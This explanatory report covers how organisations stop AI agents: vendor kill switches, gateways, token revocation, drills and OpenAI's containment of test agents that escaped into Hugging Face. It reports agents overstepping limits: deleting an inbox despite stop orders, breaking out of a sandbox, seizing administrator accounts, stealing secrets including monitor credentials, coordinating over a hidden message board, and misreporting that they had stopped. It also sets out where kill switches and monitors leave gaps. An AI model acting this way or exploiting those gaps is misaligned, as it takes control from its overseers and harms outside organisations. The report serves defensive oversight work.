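The withdrawal protected machines that connected after 05:27, but any machine that had already received the file kept it on disk. When such a machine restarted, the sensor loaded early, as designed, read the file and crashed the machine again. Many machines repeated this cycle without running long enough to fetch a correction. CrowdStrike's command channel depended on the software that the file had disabled.

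People therefore had to repair the machines in person. Schmidt describes administrators going round thousands of computers, sometimes for days. Many of the disks were encrypted, and staff had to type in a long recovery key for each, according to Forrester's *The CrowdStrike Moment Calls For A Redefinition Of Business Resilience*. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that Delta reset 40,000 servers by hand. Rented cloud machines were easier to repair, because the cloud provider can work on a machine's disk without starting the machine. Microsoft and CrowdStrike developed a method to speed up repairs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

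CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that had never crashed. The recovery rate among the crashed machines was therefore probably lower, although ITPro took the first figure to mean that 97% of the affected devices were working again.

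The purchasing agent could fail in the same way. If the updater is part of the agent's harness and version 8 of the harness crashes on startup, the machine will never process the vendor's signed order to return to version 7. The updater should therefore be a separate program, and the wholesaler should keep a second way to access the machine, such as the cloud provider's console, that works when the harness is down.

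### An honest mistake and a captured publisher

In 2020 a signed update did serious damage for a different reason. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, added hidden code to Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies used to monitor their networks. They had broken into the system on which its American maker, SolarWinds, built the program. SolarWinds unknowingly signed and published the altered version. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders used it to break into a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December, about nine months after the first infected updates went out.

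CrowdStrike controlled its own update system throughout, and its mistake was obvious within minutes. The SolarWinds intruders controlled part of the publisher's systems and wanted customers' machines to keep working so that the intrusion would go unnoticed. Trying the update on a few machines first would have exposed CrowdStrike's error, but a short trial of SolarWinds' infected Orion software would probably have revealed nothing wrong. Requiring several signatures would not have helped SolarWinds if every signer had approved the file produced by the corrupted build. As a defence, a second, independent system can build the program from the same source code and compare the results, so that an intruder has to corrupt both systems.

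The two failures also call for opposite responses. CrowdStrike's customers needed its instructions and its next update, whereas Orion's users had to stop trusting SolarWinds' updates for a time. The US cyber-security agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion or turn them off. When AI agents go wrong after an update, their overseer may not know at first whether the vendor made a mistake or was compromised. It is safer to quarantine the agents and hold further updates until the vendor has confirmed through another channel, such as a telephone call to a known number, that it still controls its systems. If the fault was an honest mistake, this precaution will delay the repair a little.

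### Staged release and its cost in speed

In a staged release, the publisher sends an update first to a small group of machines, sometimes called canaries, and then to increasingly large groups called rings. Staff watch each ring before going on to the next, and roll the update back if something breaks. CrowdStrike adopted this for its rule files after the outage, and Microsoft now requires it of the security companies in its partner programme (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). In October 2024 Australia's cyber-security centre, ASD's ACSC (2024), and its American counterparts advised software makers to put configuration changes through the same defined phases as code. The web-traffic company Cloudflare did not do this in November 2025, when it made a small change that enlarged a configuration file. The file spread across its network and caused its worst outage in six years, according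 to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

Staging also delays good updates. Schmidt notes that customers who postpone CrowdStrike's updates will recognise the newest attacks later. Suppose the vendor of the purchasing agent has 10,000 copies running and sends a fix to 100 of them, to 900 more after two hours, and to the other 9,000 two hours after that. If the fix crashes the agent, the vendor loses 100 agents instead of 10,000. But if the fix is sound, the other 9,900 agents spend a combined 37,800 hours with the old fault. Waits of 15 minutes would reduce this to 4,725 hours.

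A fifteen-minute wait would probably have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's error. It would not help with the purchasing agent, which reorders once a night, because a mistake in the quantities would not show until the next morning. The wait has to last until the fault appears, and the vendor can only guess how long that will take.

CrowdStrike's July file is weak support for skipping staged release, because it was not an urgent fix. The company described it as a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and delaying it a few hours would have done little harm. CrowdStrike had built a fast route for emergencies but used it for routine updates too. A publisher can reserve that route for attacks already under way, and even then run the file on real machines for a few minutes first.

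An agent's overseer can often also stop the losses before releasing a repair. The wholesaler can close the ordering portal immediately, then send the repair through its rings at the usual pace. This works only where the agent's task can wait. Closing the portal also affects the whole fleet at once, so the company should rehearse it on a few agents beforehand.

### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the faulty code within weeks. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading from it, and CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release, not only the first for each template. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes larger changes. A sensor that detects repeated crashes can restart the machine in a safe mode without human help, though CrowdStrike gives no figures for how often this has worked. Customers can set separate schedules for test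 machines, office computers and critical systems, or pin a machine to one version of the rules. These controls also shift some of the risk to customers, who will miss later protection if they pin a version and forget about it.

Microsoft has added quick machine recovery, which lets a Windows 11 computer that cannot start connect to the internet from a separate recovery system and look for a repair, the independent channel that the crashed machines lacked. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that the feature works only after Microsoft publishes a fix and does not roll the computer back. Microsoft turned it on by default for home users but left businesses, which were hit hardest by the 2024 outage, to enable it themselves.

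Moving security software out of the kernel will take longer. In 2025 CrowdStrike still called kernel access critical. In March 2026 CIO Dive reported that about a dozen companies were working with Microsoft on the move, which had no published completion date. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, objects that a sensor outside the kernel has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware can try to switch it off. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expects some products to stay in the kernel while others leave.

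CrowdStrike, which has since begun selling a way to stop AI agents, has so far paid little in court over the outage. Schmidt argues that such failures will recur as long as customers, not suppliers, bear the cost. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by shareholders who alleged that the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. He ruled that they had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud, and did not decide whether CrowdStrike had tested its updates properly. Delta is still suing, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its case proceed.

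## Commercial kill switches for company agents

In February 2026 Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her e-mail. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to check another inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved. The agent began wiping the inbox without her approval.

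Yue was following the agent's work on her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes the screenshot she posted. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop. The agent kept deleting until she reached the Mac mini and ended the processes by hand.

Her instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier material to fit the model's text limit, and the instruction was lost. The agent later wrote the instruction into a memory file that survives compaction, but the agent could still disregard it.

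Readers told Yue that OpenClaw's makers had built in a fixed command, the single word "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone. If the readers were right, a stop command was available, but she did not know the wording.

A company with agents on hundreds of rented machines cannot send someone to each machine to stop them. Several software companies now sell remote kill switches that operate outside the model, in the identity system that issues an agent's credentials, in a gateway, or on the host computer. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether an agent that can escape its limits could also turn off its kill switch. In laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

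### Okta: refusing new credentials

Okta sells software that manages logins and access rights for people and agents and issues their tokens. The "kill switch" in Okta for AI Agents is a manual procedure. As Okta described it in June 2026, an administrator must disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

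Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent is placing an order every two minutes when a night manager notices the inflated quantities. The supplier's portal accepts tokens from the wholesaler's Okta system, and the agent's current token runs from 2:00 to 3:00. The manager calls an administrator, who has disabled all three items by 2:14. The agent can still place about 23 orders before 3:00. Revoking the token as well may stop the orders at once, but some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. If the portal works this way, it will accept the revoked token until 3:00.

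As with any revocation, the process keeps running and can still use keys from elsewhere, such as one the supplier issued directly. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off the wholesaler's other software, such as its delivery-planning system, if that gets its tokens from the same server.

In June, Okta's switch did not trigger automatically in response to an agent's behaviour. Okta advised customers who needed a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and write down the steps for staff to follow. It listed automatic triggers as a planned feature.

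### MuleSoft: blocking requests to the model

MuleSoft, which sells software that connects business systems, offers a gateway that can sit between a company's agents and the models they use. The company gives each model an entry point, called a model proxy, and applies two policies to it. One looks for suspicious behaviour, and the other blocks agents an administrator has decided to stop. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes the procedure.

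The detection policy has built-in rules for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. Customers can describe other faults in their own words. When a rule matches, the agent appears on a list for review, but nothing else happens to it until an administrator reads its alert history and either dismisses the alerts or confirms a quarantine. By default, the policy waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and kind of fault, so someone who overlooks the first alert may not get another for some time.

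No built-in rule covers the purchasing agent's order for twelve times too many saucepans. The night manager has found the fault herself, and an administrator can enter the agent's exact identifier in the policy's list of blocked agents. The gateway then blocks the agent's next request to the model. An order that the harness is already submitting still goes through, but the harness can't generate another without the model. Blocking the agent this way is much quicker than waiting for a token to expire, and it leaves the process in place with its state intact for an investigator.

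MuleSoft's quarantine blocks an agent from every model proxy that carries the blocking policy. MuleSoft says this stops the agent from acting, but the agent's tools and tokens still work, so anything that can run without consulting a model continues. The agent also continues if it can reach a model another way, either through a proxy where someone forgot to apply the policy or through a small model on its own machine. Once the fault is repaired, an administrator restores access with a few clicks, and MuleSoft logs both the stop and the restart.

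### CrowdStrike: the gateway now, the host computer later

On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch for Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring and controlling agents that it had launched in September. Two months earlier, when asked about such a switch, its product chief, AJ Shipley, said CrowdStrike did not have one in the form customers might expect. The interview appeared in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026), part of event coverage that CrowdStrike sponsored.

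The switch is meant to end the agent on the computer where it runs, prevent it from restarting on that machine or group of machines, and cut its access to the company's network. An authorised person triggers it, and the system records the action. CrowdStrike describes the switch as available today, but the part that ends the agent works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". An endpoint is a computer that runs CrowdStrike's sensor. At launch, the product therefore stopped agents in much the same place as MuleSoft's does, and the feature that would set it apart, ending agents on the endpoint, was not yet available.

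CrowdStrike itself makes the best case for the missing endpoint stop. In a second announcement that day, CrowdStrike (2026) argued that tools which only monitor network traffic cannot stop an action on the computer itself, and detect nothing when an agent uses a locally stored model. Until the endpoint stop arrives, the termination feature of CrowdStrike's own switch cannot stop actions on the computer either.

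If an administrator triggered the switch for the purchasing agent, the gateway would refuse its next request to the model, and the harness could not restart on the same machine. The agent would also lose access to the company network, including the stock database, but the announcement does not specify whether it would lose access to outside sites such as a supplier's portal. Once the endpoint stop is available, the sensor should be able to end the harness process directly, regardless of which model it uses or which tokens it holds.

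A host-based stop works only where the company has installed the sensor. An agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, can be hidden from a sensor outside it. CrowdStrike has therefore arranged with Anthropic to run its sensor inside the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A host-based stop also carries the risk that one mistake disrupts many machines at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024. An administrator who picks the wrong group of machines could stop every agent on them.

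| | Okta | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stop takes effect | Identity system | Gateway to the models | Gateway at launch, host computer planned |
| What the administrator does | Disables three items and revokes live tokens | Reviews the alerts and confirms quarantine | Triggers the switch |
| What the agent loses | New tokens | Models behind the blocking policy | Models behind the gateway, the company network, and the ability to restart on chosen machines |
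| What may continue | Actions using live tokens or keys from other issuers | Scripts that need no model, and agents with another route to one | Processes already running, until the host stop arrives, and agents on machines without the sensor |

Other vendors have similar products. IT Brew describes Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September, as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that leave their boundaries. Microsoft has announced Agent 365 and Project Perception, which The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* says will continuously track what agents do, what they can access and whether a company can still trust them. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* also lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Trust3 AI's Agent DOS among products that can block an agent. Agent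 DOS can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level.

A company can use all three places together. For the purchasing agent, a sensible order is to block the model at the gateway first, because that takes effect within one step, then revoke the tokens, and finally end the process once someone has copied its state.

### Helpers, scheduled jobs and agents nobody registered

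The purchasing agent may have started a helper for each supplier. Whether blocking the main agent also stops the helpers depends on how the company has assigned identities. If the helpers' tokens carry the main agent's identifier, a gateway such as MuleSoft's blocks them all, but the wholesaler cannot stop one and leave the rest working. If each helper has its own identifier, a block that exactly matches the main agent's identifier does not stop any of the helpers.

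*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, which write and run software on a developer's computer. The experiments showed that an agent can report a task as stopped while the underlying process keeps running, and that sub-agents inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. A sub-agent may therefore still have everything it needs to work after its parent agent has ended. The experiments did not cover commercial kill switches, which act from outside the agent, but they are a reason not to accept an agent's own report that it has stopped.

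Scheduled jobs can still start after an agent has been stopped. The wholesaler's agent starts every night from a timer on the host. After an Okta stop, the next night's run starts normally but cannot get a token. After a MuleSoft stop, it starts but is refused each time it contacts the model. CrowdStrike's switch should prevent the run from starting, if the timer is on a machine the administrator selected. A job that the agent created for itself is harder to catch. For example, the agent might have written a script that repeats a standing order every Monday, using a key from the supplier. The script needs neither a model nor an Okta token, so it would keep ordering for as long as the key works.

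Administrators cannot select an agent that the company does not know about. Okta's procedure starts from an agent's record, and MuleSoft requires customers to register each agent with a unique name and identifier and link it to its model proxies. If an employee connects a home-made agent to the ordering portal with her own password, it appears in neither system as an agent. Falcon Guardian's functions include finding such "shadow" agents as well as approved ones, according to TechRadar. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew that companies inventory all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each one an identity, so that staff can withdraw access through the controls their cloud provider already offers.

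### Stopping the whole family

A recursive shutdown stops an agent, everything it started, everything those helpers started, and so on. This requires a record, kept outside the agents, of which agent started which. If the overseer stops the main agent first, its helpers keep running, and the only list of them may have been in the main agent's memory. If the overseer stops the helpers first, the main agent may notice that work is missing and start new ones.

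The overseer can avoid both problems by first withdrawing the whole family's permission to start new agents, so that none can join during the shutdown. Next the overseer suspends the main agent, follows the record down to the last helper, and stops each one. Someone then compares the record with the gateway's log and the list of running processes, in case a helper started without being recorded. On a single machine, if the harness puts an agent and all its descendants in one operating system group, the operator can stop them all with one command. That command doesn't stop helpers on other machines or at other companies.

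The wholesaler has authority only over its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments, where no organisation can act alone. If the purchasing agent has asked a supplier's agent to arrange delivery, the wholesaler can cancel the request but cannot stop the supplier's agent. The wholesaler needs an agreed contact at the supplier, and preferably a contract clause obliging the supplier to act on a stop request within a stated time.

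Time limits help with whatever the record has missed. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". CrowdStrike's identity product grants an agent access only for the length of its task, according to Shipley in SiliconANGLE. A useful rule is that no helper's credential may outlast that of the agent that started it, so a forgotten helper cannot keep access for long after its parent loses it. Choosing the duration involves the same trade-off between late stops and false stops as any expiring authorisation. A company can also limit how long the process itself may run, which stops an agent that no longer does useful work but still holds a connection open.

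### Drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should not give an agent access to its systems until the agent has passed a stand-down drill. In the drill, someone orders the agent to stop, and staff check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article says agents must also be tested together, because testing them one at a time can miss what a group does, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

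The wholesaler could run a drill against a dummy copy of a supplier's portal. Staff would start the purchasing agent with all its helpers, wait until several purchase orders were in progress, and send the stop command through the usual console. They would then find the last order in the dummy portal's log, the last query in the database's log and the last request at the gateway, and list the processes still running on the host. The real stopping time is the time from the stop command to the latest of the logged events. Staff should leave everything alone until after the next scheduled start, or they won't see whether the nightly timer and the Monday script restart the agent.

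Such a drill would also show whether the night manager knows whom to call and whether the administrator remembers to revoke the live tokens. With a drill, Yue would have learned within a minute which word her agent accepted as a stop command. The drill should end with a restart, because a company that has never restarted an agent may hesitate to stop it.

Buyers have another reason to run their own tests. CrowdStrike's launch announcement includes praise from a customer but no measured stopping times, and MuleSoft describes quarantine as instant in its instructions without reporting a test. A customer's test of its own agents on its own network is better evidence than these vendors' descriptions of what their products should do, although it covers only the agents and faults the customer thought to include.

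### When stopping does damage

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is moving 50,000 stock records from an old database to a new one, copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone stops the agent after 31,000 records, the sales staff will find those records in the new database and the other 19,000 in the old one.

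A partial stop is more dangerous. If the agent's token for the new database lapses while its token for the old one still works, the copying fails but the deleting may continue. Unless the harness checks that records have been copied before deleting them, the overseer's attempt to stop the agent could destroy the remaining 19,000. An overseer who revokes credentials one at a time should therefore start with those that let the agent delete or overwrite data.

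Database designers solved a similar problem with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Agents mostly lack an equivalent for their work as a whole. Li and colleagues compared agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that agents lacked 65 of them, including transactions. The wholesaler can still plan the migration so that a stop does little harm. The agent can copy everything first and delete nothing until a person has checked the new database. It can also work in batches of 100 records and log each finished batch, so that whoever resumes the job knows where to begin.

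If the agent processes records in batches of up to 100, the company can offer two kinds of stop. An orderly stop lets the agent finish its current batch, which takes at most 100 seconds at one record a second. An immediate stop halts the agent even in the middle of a batch. The orderly stop is usually better if the agent is merely slow or confused. If an attacker controls the agent, or it is deleting the wrong records, the immediate stop is usually better because every extra second adds to the damage, although somebody will have to repair the broken batch afterwards.

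A security vendor lacks the business knowledge to make this decision. Shipley told SiliconANGLE that only the customer knows how critical a given system is. IT Brew also raises the question of who may use the kill switch, the vendor or the company's head of IT, when a vendor has built the agent into the company's software. The vendor and the company can settle this in their contract, which can also list the tasks for which an orderly stop is the default.

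### Redirecting the agent instead

Check Point, a security company, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology news site ETN. The company says the system must stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people cannot react fast enough. But it thinks agents far more often cause problems by pursuing their assigned tasks too single-mindedly. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it may use a tool it should not touch, delete files or fetch data without permission. Shutting it down stops its useful work as well as the harmful step. Check Point also warns that employees will find ways around security software that interrupts work too readily.

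Its alternative is to steer the agent. A checker compares each action the agent plans with the user's original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones, and where possible offers the agent a safe way to continue. In the stock migration, it might stop the agent from deleting the old records and suggest archiving them instead.

Check Point tested offering agents a safe alternative to dangerous actions in a research environment. This prevented attacks about as well as blocking the actions, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. ETN gives no figures for either result and notes that the experiment did not measure a commercial product's performance. Check Point sells security software and has an interest in persuading companies that they need more than an off switch.

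The reported result also only partly supports Check Point's argument for steering, because it concerns attacks, while the argument is mainly about over-eager agents that nobody has attacked. The finding on completed tasks is more relevant, because it suggests that a company can block individual actions without losing much of the agent's work. However, it does not show how often the checker would recognise an over-eager step as dangerous.

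Yue's agent is a good candidate for steering. She originally told it to suggest deletions and wait. A checker that stored this instruction separately from the conversation would still have had it after compaction, and could have blocked the first deletion while letting the agent go on listing messages. The purchasing agent is a poor candidate because an order for 48 saucepans looks consistent with its task unless the checker has information about the cases of twelve.

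Steering also depends partly on the agent's cooperation. A block outside the model works without it, but the agent may ignore the suggested alternative and look for another way to get the same result. A company that steers its agents therefore still needs a kill switch, and repeated blocked actions are a reasonable signal for using it.

### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, objects that products like CrowdStrike's solve the easier problem. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, since a driver still has to know when to press it. He says the hard part is working out in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Parnes has a commercial interest too, since Mitiga also sells security.

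The example of the purchasing agent supports his objection. The agent uses its own credentials, contacts the usual supplier and sends orders at the usual rate. Sherlock suggests watching for sudden rises in requests, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission refusals, none of which this agent would show. A custom rule at the gateway could flag orders far above past consumption, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand. Without the night manager, the wholesaler might not learn of the fault until the lorries arrived.

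In Yue's case, by contrast, stopping the agent was harder than detecting the problem. She saw that something was wrong within minutes at most and knew which agent was responsible, but could not stop it from her phone. Detection is easy when a person is watching a single agent do something conspicuous. It becomes harder than stopping the agent when a company has hundreds of agents working overnight and the fault looks like ordinary business.

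CrowdStrike's other announcements suggest that it accepts much of this. On the day it launched the switch, CrowdStrike (2026) also presented a detector for agent behaviour that is abnormal but breaks no rule, and said it would buy Fiddler, whose software records what agents did and why. Its product page lists as "coming soon" a system that learns how each user and agent normally behaves and detects deviations.

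Better detection would also strengthen the case for automatic stops. Okta, MuleSoft and CrowdStrike all leave the decision to a person, which protects good agents from false alarms but delays the stop until an administrator responds. MuleSoft's customers can undo a mistaken quarantine in seconds, so an automatic block on the purchasing agent would do little harm even if it were wrong several times a month. An automatic block on the migration agent could require a day of repairs. A company could therefore allow automatic stops for agents that can safely pause and require a person's decision for the rest. A shorter list of alarms, such as clear signs of a hijacking, could stop any agent at once.

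Parnes's last requirement, proof of what the agent did, depends on records that the agent cannot alter. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents write their own audit logs. To find out which orders to cancel, the wholesaler should start with the supplier's portal and the gateway's log, and use the agent's account only to explain those records.

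## How OpenAI contained its agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI had not intended this, and it did not begin to stop them for more than a week. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the fullest account of its response. The company was describing its own failure, but it included several details that reflect badly on it and had CrowdStrike check the key findings.

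The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its commercial products, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

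### An alert, an outage and a restart

The first warning came in late May. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board at that time, and saw agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious traffic in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

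The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, engineers rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness they had found and stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

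OpenAI had quarantined and patched the service but had not changed the agents. The rebuild wiped their messages, but it could not remove what the main research model had learned while training with the message board and internet access available. The test also still contained tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart.

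The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June, because OpenAI had since learned that agents had taken over one of its systems. Part of the explanation is that the responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. They treated the incident as a compromised server, when the larger problem was a group of agents that had learned to work together.

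Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to later runs, and interrupting the tests on 5 July did not prevent it. A stop in June would have helped only if investigators had used the time to find out what the agents were doing and somebody had refused to restart the tests until they knew. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a judgement made at the start of the test. He argues that each new ability an agent acquires should prompt a fresh decision on whether the task continues.

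The times in OpenAI's report give these delays, in UTC where the hour is known:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about an ExploitGym run | 5 July: OpenAI takes the service offline | 8 days |
| 5 July: service offline | 7 July: cyber tests resume | 2 days |
| 7 July: cyber tests resume | 11 July: intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 4 days |
| 11 July, 04:38: agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face | 19 July, 12:03: alert at OpenAI | 8 days 7 hours |
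| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 19 July, 17:37: responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 19 July: alert | 29 July: OpenAI shuts down the last copy it found of the research model's family | 10 days |

### Stopping the agents and cleaning up

The alert on 19 July was for unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own research systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended on 13 July without setting off any alarm at OpenAI. If the agents had then left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its part in the intrusion much later, or only from Hugging Face.

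Responders made the first stops five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents took over one of the underlying machines, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report any interference with the tool, but an overseer should assume that agents with such credentials may be able to stop it from detecting them. At 17:34, three minutes before the stops began, agents solved one of the problems they had been assigned.

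OpenAI then widened its measures step by step.

| Date | Measure | What it covered | What it missed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs, then blocked new ones | The agents at work on that test | Other work that used the same models |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 message stores and began rebuilding the affected systems | Access that agents had gained inside OpenAI | Credentials that agents had taken from outsiders |
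| 20 July | Denied outside network access to every workload in that research environment | Escape routes that nobody had yet found | Harmless research lost its access too |
| 23–29 July | Shut down the research model's family and locked its weights | Further use of the model behind most of the intrusion | One little-used copy escaped notice until 29 July |

Blocking the test was the quickest way to end the immediate danger, but it would not have been enough on its own, because the research model could have behaved the same way on a different task, as it had in training. Removing the accounts also mattered because on 19 July agents running on a second internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down every agent running on the research model would not have closed that route.

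The network block was the bluntest measure. A patch works only against a known weakness, and the agents had repeatedly found weaknesses that OpenAI had not. Cutting outside access does not require knowing how the next escape would work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar step across OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI paused inference, the running of trained models, wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a limited route for running code and reviewed the workloads one at a time.

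The last row of the table shows how hard it is to disable a model completely, even for the company that made it. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and each can run on its own. Teams had reported all the family's workloads shut down by 23 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint to shut down. It moved the checkpoints it knew of into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and began changing the keys that protected them. An overseer needs a list of every copy of a model before an emergency, just as a company needs a list of its agents.

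### What Hugging Face had already done

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Its announcement described "tens of thousands of automated actions", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the intrusion was serious enough to be reported to the authorities before either company understood its cause. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model offered a defensive solution.

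OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that the attacker was OpenAI's. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.)

The link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in became clear on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced and disabled two of them in response to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

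Hugging Face could revoke those credentials without knowing who the attacker was. But it could not stop the agents, which stayed active inside OpenAI until 19 July, and it could replace only the credentials it knew were exposed. The two companies needed each other's evidence but did not compare it until three days after their first conversation. A developer that tests agents with cyber abilities could shorten this delay by checking its own network records as soon as another company reports an attack by AI agents.

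OpenAI announced its involvement in the intrusion on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then asked the company to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Lawmakers responded with bills on shutting down AI systems. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity extended well beyond Hugging Face. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

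### Who could stop a run

OpenAI's report attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call response staff, but it does not identify who made the final decision or who could have overruled them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how to respond to critical safety incidents and who is responsible for managing risk, but staff still had to decide whether agents misbehaving in a test were a security incident, a safety incident or just an odd test result.

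OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its old categories and may need several specialist teams. It is adding a procedure for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, to its incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart would have mattered most on 7 July, because engineers who have just repaired a service can judge whether it works but may know little about the agents that will use it.

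OpenAI's tools for stopping runs were also inadequate. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 but did not fully block new ones until July 20. OpenAI is building a control that can find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task.

### The 30-minute rule

By 18 August OpenAI had introduced a new monitoring system and a rule for what happens after an alarm. OpenAI describes layered monitoring, in which everything gets a light check and anything that looks suspicious gets a more intensive one.

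The first layer consists of classifiers, small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). When a classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's actions, the whole sequence of events and the model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting). They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

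OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end the experiment.

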